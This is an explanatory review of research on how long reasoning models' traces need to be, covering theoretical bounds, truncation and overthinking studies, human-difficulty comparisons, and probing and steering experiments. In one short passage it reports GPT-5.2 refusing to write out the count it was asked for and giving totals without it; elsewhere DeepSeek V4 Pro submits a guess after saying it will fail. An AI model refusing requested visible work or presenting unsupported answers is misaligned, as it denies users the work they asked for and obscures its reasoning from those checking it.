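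| Problem | BAPO | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of *n* digits | *n* | – |
| Parity of *n* digits (is the number of ones even or odd?) | one step is enough | *n* |
| Triplet matching in a list of *n* numbers | *n* | – |
| Reachability with *m* links and *v* points | *m* | *m* log *v* |
| Middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit binary numbers | – | *n* |
| Median of *n* numbers | – | *n* |

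Both reachability bounds are proportional to the length of the input. They look different because Tomlinson and colleagues count each link as one token, whereas Amiri and colleagues write the points in binary, which makes the input about *m* log *v* digits long.

Some hard problems need far fewer tokens than their input contains. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to start at the first entry and make *k* jumps. A BAPO cannot do this in one step if *k* grows with the list, but it can do it with *k* reasoning tokens, however long the list is. Input length is therefore not always a good measure of workload.

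### Why the two frameworks disagree about parity

In the BAPO framework, parity is easy because one bit is enough to summarise the first part of the input. That bit records whether the first part contains an even or odd number of ones, and the model combines it with the second part to get the answer. The framework does not cover how a transformer would compute the bit, since the oracle can compute anything.

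In the hard-attention framework, the model has to compute that bit with a fixed number of heads, each reading one position. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing some of the input digits can make every head attend to those digits. If the trace is short compared with the input, fixing a limited number of further digits determines every token in the trace and the final answer, even though most of the input can still change. That is impossible for parity, because changing any one digit changes the answer. A BAPO limits only how much information the model can pass on, while hard attention also limits what it can compute.

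It is still unclear which framework describes real transformers better. Some theoretical transformers can compute parity without a trace, but training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 digits, traces that gave the running parity after every digit worked well. Traces that gave it only after every second or third digit also worked, but sparser ones failed. The necessary length still grew with the input, but it was about a third of the length needed to give the parity after every digit. DeepSeek-R1's and o1-mini's traces for parity and multiplication also grew at least in proportion to the input.

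Both sets of bounds concern the worst case, so a model could need fewer tokens on most inputs. They also don't account for tools. A model that can run code could answer a majority question with one short command.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their predictions on majority, triplet matching and reachability, with 500 examples at each of six input sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. At low, medium and high effort, it was nearly perfect on all three problems, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell to chance when it was limited to 128 thinking tokens, its smallest allowance. With no set limit, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at the largest size, but got only about 75% of the larger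 majority problems right.

Rising token counts do not prove that the models needed the tokens, since a model might habitually write more when the input is longer. The best evidence against that explanation comes from problems that are easy for a BAPO. On two of these, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings are equal, the models were nearly perfect without reasoning. When they did reason, they used no more tokens on large inputs than on small ones, whereas their token counts grew on the problems where the theory requires growth.

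Tomlinson and colleagues tested small budgets by turning off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and having it reason in the visible reply, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words improved accuracy but left it well short of perfect on larger inputs. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect even at size 101, which suggests that its hidden reasoning on these problems is much longer than necessary. The failures at 50 and 100 words fit the theory, but the model may also have planned poorly for the word limit, and the theory does not predict where between 50 and 200 words the minimum should be.

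The same test did not work for the majority problem. GPT-5.2 often gave a total without writing out the count, and the total was sometimes wrong. In some replies it refused to write out the count. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained or instructed it not to reveal its reasoning. Its low accuracy on visible majority problems is therefore weak evidence of how many tokens the problem needs.

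### What a model can do without the content of its trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether only the number of tokens matters, as Lee and colleagues' single curve might suggest. They replaced traces with text that contains no reasoning, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question. They also proved a limit on how well any transformer can do after such a replacement.

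The proof relies on a transformer having a fixed number of layers, so it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence when producing one token. A trace adds sequential steps because the model can write a token, read it back and continue from there. Filler adds room for parallel work but carries no results from one step to the next. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy possible with a number of sequential steps that stays fixed however long the input is. They prove that no transformer, however it was trained, can exceed this ceiling once filler replaces its trace.

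In their main test, the model gets a list of rotations drawn from a set of 60 and must find the single rotation that has the same effect as all of them in order. Because the order matters, counting how often each rotation occurs is not enough. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rotation were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. Without such a trace, accuracy on long lists can be no better than guessing, which is 1 in 60 or 1.7%, provided that a standard conjecture about circuits holds. With filler, random tokens or a fixed template in place of the trace, the transformers were right between 1.5% and 1.9% of the time.

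He and his colleagues also trained transformers to do the task without a reasoning trace. A model with two layers could track about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight about 110. A deeper model can do more computation per token, which is one reason the minimum length differs between models.

When He and colleagues trained models to write the running result only after every second rotation, or less often, accuracy was no better than guessing. This is more likely a failure of training than evidence that the task permits no compression. The four-layer models that tracked about 30 rotations without a trace had received feedback on the running result at every position, so a model that size should easily be able to combine two rotations at a time.

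Larger models also depended on their traces. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, got 62% of lists of four rotations right with its trace and at most 3% without it. But it also depended on its trace in two related tasks whose ceiling is 100%, so these results do not show that the theoretical limit caused the drop. A list of four is short enough for a suitably trained model to solve in one step.

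Replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500 the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. These losses are good evidence that the content of traces matters, but they don't show how much of it was necessary. If the first tenth of a trace had contained all the useful work, replacing the whole trace would have lowered accuracy just as much. Measuring how much is necessary requires cutting traces at different points.

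He et al. argue that a developer can remove anything the model could have written without building on earlier steps, such as a restatement of the question. The remaining steps each depend on previous ones, and on a task with a low ceiling, compressing them further reduces accuracy.

### Which bounds depend on unproved assumptions

The BAPO and hard-attention bounds are unconditional within their frameworks, but the 1-in-60 ceiling depends on the conjecture that NC¹ is not contained in TC⁰. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that can count. NC¹ circuits use simpler gates, but their depth can grow slowly with the input. Most complexity theorists believe that some NC¹ problems are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. He and colleagues also have a version that needs no conjecture. It shows that if a transformer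 stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, then without the content of its trace it cannot do better than guessing on the parity of long strings.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use several other assumptions to work out what traces of different lengths make possible:

| Growth of the trace | What a transformer can do | Assumption behind the limit |
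|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in the input | Little more than without a trace; it cannot solve reachability | NL ≠ L |
| Proportional to the input | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, but not recognise every context-free language | Recognising these languages takes more than roughly quadratic time |
| Polynomial in the input | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | None |

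L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and NL is the equivalent class for a computer that can also make lucky guesses. Context-free languages are sets of strings with nested structure, such as correctly matched brackets. The fastest known methods for recognising them take about as long as multiplying matrices. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a November 2026 OpenAI paper puts the exponent for matrix multiplication at 2.25, which is still above 2 and so does not contradict the assumption.

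In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The hypothesis held that solving certain hard problems takes exponential time, roughly because there is no way to avoid trying nearly every possible solution. None of the bounds above depends on it, but anyone who used it to argue that reasoning models must write exponentially long traces on hard logic problems would now need a different argument.

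### Growth rates and constant factors

A bound on how the minimum number of reasoning tokens grows with the input does not rule out much shorter traces. If the minimum is proportional to the input, doubling the input doubles the minimum, but the bound alone does not determine whether the model needs one token per item or a hundred. Cutting every trace by 90% would leave the growth rate unchanged.

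Working through the construction in the proof for majority gives a lower bound of about *n* / (4 × 4*ᵃ* × *b*) reasoning tokens for *n* digits. With an 8-bit summary and eight look-ups per step (*a* = *b* = 8), that is about one token for every two million digits. The true minimum may be much higher, so this bound can't be used to judge whether a real trace for 101 digits is too long.

A known method gives a better standard of comparison. In one visible reply, GPT-5.2 counted 25 digits by writing a short entry for each, with the digit and running totals of ones and digits. At a generous ten tokens per entry, 101 digits would take about 1,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro used at least eight times that many. Both totals are consistent with the bound.

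The theory is more useful as a warning about fixed token budgets. Researchers who shorten traces usually report the percentage saved on a fixed benchmark, where problems do not come in increasing sizes. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if a task's minimum grows with its input, any budget that ignores input size will eventually be too small. A limit of 200 words was enough for triplet matching with 101 numbers, but it would fail on a long enough list. Competition problems and most everyday requests have no natural size to increase, so these bounds set no minimum for them. Only experiments can show how much of a trace such a problem needs.

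## Testing whether length follows difficulty and how much of it is surplus

For problems without a proven minimum, two kinds of experiment help distinguish between the accounts. Comparing trace length with difficulty shows whether models write more on harder problems. Cutting traces off at many points shows how much of the text affected the answer.

### Mazes with a known cost

Palod and colleagues used mazes because the difficulty of most problems is a matter of judgement. Their search algorithm, A\*, repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled plus estimated distance remaining. It records one entry each time it adds a cell to its list of cells to explore and each time it explores one, so the record's length is proportional to the number of operations.

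All the training mazes came from one generator, Wilson's algorithm. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes. Its trace length followed difficulty on these mazes but not on some unfamiliar kinds, so Palod and colleagues conclude that methods that shorten reasoning to make it more efficient may rest on a flawed premise.

That conclusion rests on six maze generators and one small model. The model also failed on nearly all the grids without walls, and the length of a failed trace is weak evidence about how much work a solution takes.

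On one spatial task, trace length followed difficulty in larger models but not in a smaller one. *m2sv* (2026) is a benchmark in which models match street-level photographs to maps, with items graded by how long people took on them. Traces grew longer from easy to medium to hard items for Gemini 3 Pro and, less regularly, for Qwen3-VL-235B. Versions of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned for the task, wrote traces of nearly constant length even though they had become more accurate. Losing the link between length and difficulty may therefore be specific to small models with narrow training. The fine-tuning result also fits poorly with the familiarity account, under which length should follow difficulty best on the kind of problem a model has just trained on.

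### Thinking time in people and models

Human reaction times measure difficulty independently of any model. According to MIT News, researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute found that reasoning models do the most processing on the kinds of problems that take people longest. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations in that work, by de Varda and colleagues, ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic.

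A correlation between trace length and human reaction time could come partly from reading, because longer questions take people more time whatever their difficulty. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns choosing between possible explanations, question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with reaction time. After the study controlled for question length, the correlation between reaction time and trace length was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

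The relation between trace length and the time people take can also be weak. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues, including 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. On these puzzles, the rank correlations were 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model. Even at 0.30, the two rankings share less than a tenth of their variation. Noise probably accounts for some of the weakness, since each puzzle had only one trace per model and about ten human attempts.

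Wang also compared successful and failed attempts. For the four models with enough data, failed traces on the visual puzzles were longer by 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. This could be because harder puzzles cause more failures, so Wang then compared attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than models that solved it. The pattern was similar on a set of intuitive reasoning questions but less clear on a relational reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors.

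This makes any correlation between length and difficulty harder to interpret. Models may write more on hard problems because the solutions take more work, or because they fail more often and their failed attempts run long. The task account describes only the first explanation.

*Think Fast* reduces this problem by counting only the shortest correct attempt at each question. It defines difficulty by how often models get a question right without reasoning. Across 16 tasks, o3-mini's token use had a rank correlation of about −0.7 with that accuracy, so questions that are hard to answer directly tended to get longer traces. Pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate this correlation, but it is still the best evidence here that length follows the work a problem requires.

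The effort setting seems to have little influence on which problems get relatively long traces. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that changing the setting on two GPT-OSS models did not change how closely their trace lengths matched human reaction times. If that is true of other models, training determines how relative trace length varies across problems.

### The hardest mathematics problems

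If length simply followed difficulty, the hardest problems would produce the longest traces. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved when the benchmark was built. Level 0 problems have known solutions, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. The table shows average output in thousands of tokens.

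| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

Four of the six models wrote the fewest tokens on the hardest level, and only Kimi K2.6 wrote the most there. Success at level 0 does not explain the decline, since failed runs also got shorter. Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs fell from 101,700 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900.

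Wang, Motwani and their colleagues think the models abandon each approach sooner on harder problems. The three models whose traces they could read changed approach more often as difficulty rose, with GLM 5.1 going from 1.04 to 3.00 changes per 1,000 tokens. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it was going to fail and then submitted a guess. Loops occurred in at most 1% of responses, so they were not the cause of the long traces.

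These results count against using length as a measure of difficulty, but they are only weak evidence against the task account, which doesn't cover problems the model cannot solve at any length. The results are also limited because the benchmark's developers assigned the difficulty levels by judgement, level 0 has only ten problems, and each model usually had one attempt per problem.

### Cutting a trace at every step

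Surplus can be measured more directly than difficulty. The method is to stop a finished trace early, make the model answer, and see whether the missing part mattered. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this on a large scale:

1. The model writes a complete trace.
2. Software divides the trace into *n* steps at blank lines, merging short passages until the steps average about 256 tokens.
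3. For each *k* from 0 to *n*, the software keeps the first *k* steps, closes the trace, and has the model generate 16 answers.
4. The share of correct answers is *P(k)*, and the number of tokens kept is *L(k)*.

The reference point *k*\* is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Two measures follow from it:

*overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*) ÷ L(n)*

*accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n)*

Take an invented trace of 2,048 tokens in eight equal steps:

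| Tokens kept | 0 | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,280 | 1,536 | 1,792 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 |

The highest score is 15, which the model first reaches with 1,024 tokens. The overthinking ratio is therefore 1 − 1,024/2,048, or 50%. Accuracy then falls from 15/16 to 13/16 at 2,048 tokens, a degradation of 12.5 percentage points.

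Guan and colleagues applied the procedure to 92,448 traces from six open-weight models. These are the averages across models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy with full trace | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
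| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

Reasoning nearly doubled average accuracy, but almost two-thirds of the reasoning came after the best point. This surplus differed between models on the same questions, from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On AIME, the Qwen model wrote 15,649 tokens on average and GPT-OSS wrote 8,210. Multiplying those lengths by the share before the best point gives about 5,700 and 5,400 tokens. The estimate is rough because it applies an average share to traces of very different lengths, but it suggests that the two models needed similar amounts of reasoning and differed mainly in surplus.

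Both measures are too high, though, because they are based on the best of many noisy scores. In the invented trace, one more lucky answer at 768 tokens would raise the overthinking ratio from 50% to 62.5%. For a more extreme case, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly wherever the trace is cut, so the later reasoning neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers at each of 33 cuts, the best cut will score about 75% by luck. The result will be an average measured degradation of about 25 points, with roughly half the trace counted as surplus.

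Guan and colleagues tested how the number of answers per cut affected their results. With 4 answers per cut, the overthinking ratio was 74.7% and the degradation was 11.1 points. Both were still falling at 16 answers, so the true values are probably lower than 64.3% and 9.0 points. This upward bias should be largest on questions where the model's answers vary most, which may partly explain the large degradation on GPQA-Diamond.

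The token counts also leave out the answers, which could run to 4,096 tokens each. For the mathematics and science questions, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model whose trace ended early could continue reasoning in its answer. Some of the reasoning that appeared to be surplus may therefore have moved into the answer.

### How redundancy changes with difficulty

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* uses a simpler version of the procedure. It considers only traces that led to a correct answer, takes one answer at each cut, and looks for the shortest opening that produces the correct answer. It treats everything after that opening as redundant. The study covers four reasoning models on 60 GSM8K problems and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces for each problem.

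Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, the first step of the trace was enough in at least half the cases. The study requires at least one step, so these cases may include many problems that the model could have solved without a trace.

MATH-500 grades its problems from 1 to 5, which makes it possible to follow redundancy as difficulty rises:

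| Model | Redundant share, level 1 | Redundant share, level 5 | Steps needed, level 1 | Steps needed, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

The number of steps needed rose 7- to 30-fold, as the task account predicts. But every model also wrote a large surplus at every level, and its size varied greatly between models. At level 5, the surpluses of QwQ and R1-Distill differed by nearly 39 percentage points on problems from the same set. Difficulty therefore affects the necessary part of the trace, and the model strongly influences the rest.

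The figures for hard problems may be too high. The study limited responses to 8,192 tokens and did not count traces that were unfinished at that limit, so the remaining traces come from problems and attempts that needed relatively few tokens.

Redundancy also depends on which model answers from the shortened trace. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same openings, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. The difference was largest for Qwen3, whose redundancy on MATH-500 was 90.9% when it answered from its own openings and 31.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. The study attributes this to Qwen3's affinity with its own writing style. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can work out more of the answer without writing it down. If so, its opening steps did not contain the solution, and the omitted tokens were redundant only for a model that strong.

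### Traces that lose a correct answer

After a model reaches a correct answer, further reasoning can leave that answer unchanged or replace it with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call the first verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking. They tested models that reason about images. After each line of a trace, they inserted a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and recorded the answer that followed.

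Depending on the model, harmful overthinking affected 3.9% to 7.8% of questions on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 6.6% to 14.2% on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images. Stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average across the benchmarks. Caldarella and colleagues also found the effect in language-only models on AIME and GPQA. Most errors in the 4,842 harmful traces they examined were logical or visual, and few were mistakes in calculation.

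That gain cannot be negative, because the complete trace is one of the options. It equals the rate of harmful overthinking. On AI2D, for example, the model DualMind-VLM scored 83.3% with its normal traces and 87.2% with ideal stopping, and the difference of 3.9 points is its harmful rate.

Luck inflates the number here too. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. Answers from successive cuts of one trace are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a lucky guess that the model later abandons still counts as a solution it lost. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, whereas harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%, against 11% for multiple choice). This is a reasonable argument against pure guessing, but it would be stronger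 if the two groups of questions had the same difficulty and trace length, because longer traces offer more chances to be briefly right.

Early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking, in which a model moves away from a correct answer. A method can save many tokens on answers that are already stable without catching these changes.

### The same reasoning in more words

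Truncating a trace also removes the reasoning at its end. An experiment that tests whether length itself matters has to change the length and keep the reasoning the same.

Comparing long and short responses does not show how much of the length is surplus. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, DeepSeek-R1 got 44% of MATH-500 problems right in the longest tenth of its responses, compared with 93% at its best lengths. But hard problems produce many of those long responses, and the token limit probably cut some of them off. Wang and Reid removed most of these confounds by comparing pairs of traces with the same plan, in which the longer trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens.

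Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. For one Qwen3 model, longer responses were clearly less accurate in the unpaired data, but this relation disappeared when the responses being compared had the same plan. Longer traces helped DeepSeek's distilled models by 1.9 points, and they helped some conventional models on GSM8K, including one from Mistral by 7.9 points. Other developers' models, built from the same base models and training recipe as DeepSeek's, didn't gain accuracy from longer traces, so the gain in DeepSeek's models seems specific to the versions it released.

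The pairs depend on another model's judgement that two traces follow the same plan. Wang and Reid repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8, and the results for reasoning models hardly changed. The pairs also don't test traces shorter than the ones the models naturally wrote. Both traces in a pair might be well above the minimum length, in which case the result shows that the surplus is harmless but not that a model could do without the shorter trace.

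In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite traces in concise and verbose versions with the same facts, operations and intermediate results. They then hid the numbers so that a model completing the trace could not copy the answer. The verbose versions usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and the gain depended on which model rewrote the traces. Filler of the same length recovered none of the gain when every number was hidden. Better explanation can therefore help a little, but extra tokens alone do not seem to.

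### Problems a model solves only sometimes

An average over a whole benchmark can hide an effect of length that appears on only some questions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled repeated responses from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and grouped the questions by how often each model solved them. Accuracy was high at almost every length on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on those it solved 25% of the time or less. Length mattered mainly on the questions in between, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and fell for responses that were much shorter or longer.

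Some of this is arithmetic, since accuracy cannot vary much on a question that a model nearly always answers correctly. The method also partly determines where the peak falls. He, Zhou and their colleagues measured each response's length against the average for correct responses, so the correct ones cluster around that average by construction. The fall in accuracy on both sides of the peak shows that wrong responses vary more in length, but it does not show that changing a response's length would change its accuracy.

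To test for a causal effect, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for shorter responses. Responses became shorter on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on the easiest and hardest questions, but it rose on a notable share of those the model had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. Some of that rise could be chance, because a model that happened to do badly on a question in the first test will tend to do better in the next. Training can also change things other than length that affect accuracy.

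The result still matters for interpreting the other experiments. If a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for a model, almost any shortening of its traces will seem harmless. Reports that shorter traces don't reduce accuracy are most convincing when the tests include many questions that the model solves only some of the time.

### Why hindsight overstates the possible savings

Every truncation study uses the answer key to find where a trace could have stopped, but a model has no answer key. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each of ten problems. It reaches a first answer after 100 tokens and uses the rest to check it. On six problems the first answer is right. On the other four, the model finds a mistake while checking and reaches the right answer after 900 tokens, so all ten final answers are correct.

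The truncation measure counts 90% of the trace as redundant on six problems and 10% on four, for an average of 58%. But if the model cannot distinguish the two groups when it reaches its first answer, stopping there would lose four of the ten answers, and only the last 100 tokens of each trace are safe to remove. The checking looks like waste on the six problems where it found nothing, but it was a sensible use of tokens given the information available at the time.

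Guan and colleagues show how the possible savings shrink as the choice of stopping point becomes less precise. When the answer key guides the choice, a separate stopping point for every trace would match the accuracy of full traces with 14.2% of the tokens. Setting one limit per question for all 16 traces would take 35.0%, and deciding only whether to reason at all on each question would take 71.4%. These figures are optimistic, because the key also makes it possible to identify questions the model will fail anyway and give them no tokens. Guan and colleagues also tested one practical method for each kind of decision, and all three did worse than the corresponding ideal.

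The same issue affects a theoretical explanation of surplus in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. In its simplified setup, a problem requires *K* successful moves, each attempt at a move succeeds with probability *p*, and only a correct final answer is rewarded. The paper proves that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, because further attempts can only improve the chance of success. That holds if the strategy cannot detect whether it has succeeded. If it can, it can stop at the *K*th success, which always gives the right answer and takes *K/p* attempts on average. Whether such a reward makes ever longer traces worthwhile therefore depends on how well the model can detect that it has finished.

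## Predicting trace length from a model's activations

Cutting traces short shows that much of their length is unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why models write so much. If the internal account is right, a model's activations before it starts writing should predict the length of the trace better than the question's difficulty does. Several groups have fitted probes that predict length well, but it is much less clear whether those probes detect anything beyond difficulty.

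### Fitting a probe and choosing what to compare it with

To test whether trace length can be predicted before a reasoning model starts its trace, researchers fit a linear probe to the model's activations at the last token of each prompt. They then compare the probe's errors on new questions with those of simpler predictors.

Activations contain thousands of numbers, so a formula can fit the training questions by luck. Sheng and colleagues reduced this risk with lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. It chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

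*Σ(y − w · h − b)² + α Σ|w|*

where the first sum runs over questions, the second over weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They fitted the formula on 90% of the MATH dataset and tested it on the other 10%.

The simplest baseline predicts the same trace length for every question. If the measure is the average absolute error in tokens, the best constant prediction is the median length. A stronger baseline uses visible features of the question, such as its length and wording, and an even stronger one uses the question's difficulty.

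Response length varies even when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, which limits how accurate any of these predictors can be. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had two conventional models answer each prompt 16 times. A typical response was 11.5% to 18.2% longer or shorter than the median for its prompt, depending on the model and the kind of task. A few were far longer; on six example prompts, the longest response was two to four times the median. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in all 16 runs, so a probe that uses only those activations can't predict this variation.

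Wang, Qian and their colleagues therefore recommend training on several runs per prompt instead of one. When they did this, using a small neural network rather than a linear formula, the average error in predicting a prompt's median length was 57 tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and 44 for Llama-3-8B. Guessing the same length for every prompt gave average errors of 132 and 95 tokens.

### Probes on five levels of mathematics problems

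Sheng and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In all five, the correlation between predicted and actual trace length exceeded 0.8 and was higher in later layers. A similar model built on Llama reached about 0.85. Sheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models plan the length of their reasoning before they begin.

The correlation of 0.84 reported for one of the models means that the probe accounts for about 71% of the variance in length (0.84²). But MATH runs from easy problems to competition problems, and a probe that detected only the difficulty level might do almost as well. For example, if the five levels were equally common, with average traces of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000 within each level, the variance would be 2 million between levels and 1 million within them. Predicting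 each level's average length would then give a correlation of √(2/3), or 0.82, without using anything about a problem except its level.

These numbers are invented, and the real share due to difficulty may be smaller. Sheng and colleagues do not compare their probe with a prediction from difficulty alone, so the correlation of 0.84 could reflect a plan for length or an estimate of difficulty.

A good fit within one model also reveals little about verbosity as a property of that model. If one model always wrote three times as much as another, separate probes would predict their lengths equally well, and one probe's weights and constant would simply be three times as large. A probe explains why a model writes more on some questions than on others, but the internal account also has to explain why some models write more than others on the same questions.

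### One direction from easy to hard

Sheng and colleagues next looked for the pattern in the activations that distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. They averaged the activations for each MATH level and subtracted the level 1 average from the average for each higher level, 2 through 5. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.99 at the layer where it was highest. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tokens the model wrote.

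Some of this agreement comes from the method, since all four vectors subtract the same level 1 average. Even five unrelated averages of similar size would give differences with cosine similarities of about 0.5. The observed 0.99 is far above that, so the activations change steadily along one line as problems get harder. But anything else that changes steadily with difficulty, such as question length or the amount of notation, could contribute to the same line.

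Sheng and colleagues applied the length probe to these vectors and got mostly positive predictions, which they take as further evidence that the direction controls length. The result adds little evidence for this, because harder problems had longer traces in the data used to fit the probe, so any successful probe would probably give a positive prediction for a vector that points from easy problems to hard ones.

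### Steering along the difficulty direction

To test for a causal effect, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors and added the result to the activations at every layer and every token, with strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. On mathematics problems, negative strengths shortened the traces and positive strengths generally lengthened them. The length of the final answer hardly changed.

Accuracy usually fell when traces got shorter. Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest single gain was on the 2024 AIME, where the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.3% to 67.1%, or 14 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, eight runs each). Differences of this size may be partly chance, since the Llama-based model scored 39.0% on the same problems without steering, 37.1% at a steering strength of 0.01 and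 42.5% at 0.015.

The results on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, are more revealing. The strengths are in the top row:

| Model | | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Tokens | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| | Accuracy | 15.4% | 23.2% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Tokens | 266 | 1,613 | 5,881 | 6,810 | 7,274 |
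| | Accuracy | 17.4% | 19.1% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Tokens | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |
| | Accuracy | 48.4% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 60.2% | 55.9% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At a strength of −0.2, both distilled models scored well below that, which suggests that steering this strong often kept them from giving a usable answer, in addition to shortening their reasoning.

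QwQ shows the same problem at an ordinary trace length. At −0.15 it wrote 6,827 tokens and scored 58.8%, close to its normal accuracy. At −0.2 it wrote only 336 fewer tokens (5%), but its accuracy was ten points lower. The shorter trace is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The Llama-based model gives a similar result on MATH-500. Steering shortened its output by 12% and lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 75.2%. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, more than three-quarters of the average trace on that benchmark came after the best stopping point. If steering had removed only such unneeded text, a 12% cut should not have lowered accuracy. Steering either removed necessary steps or damaged the reasoning in some other way.

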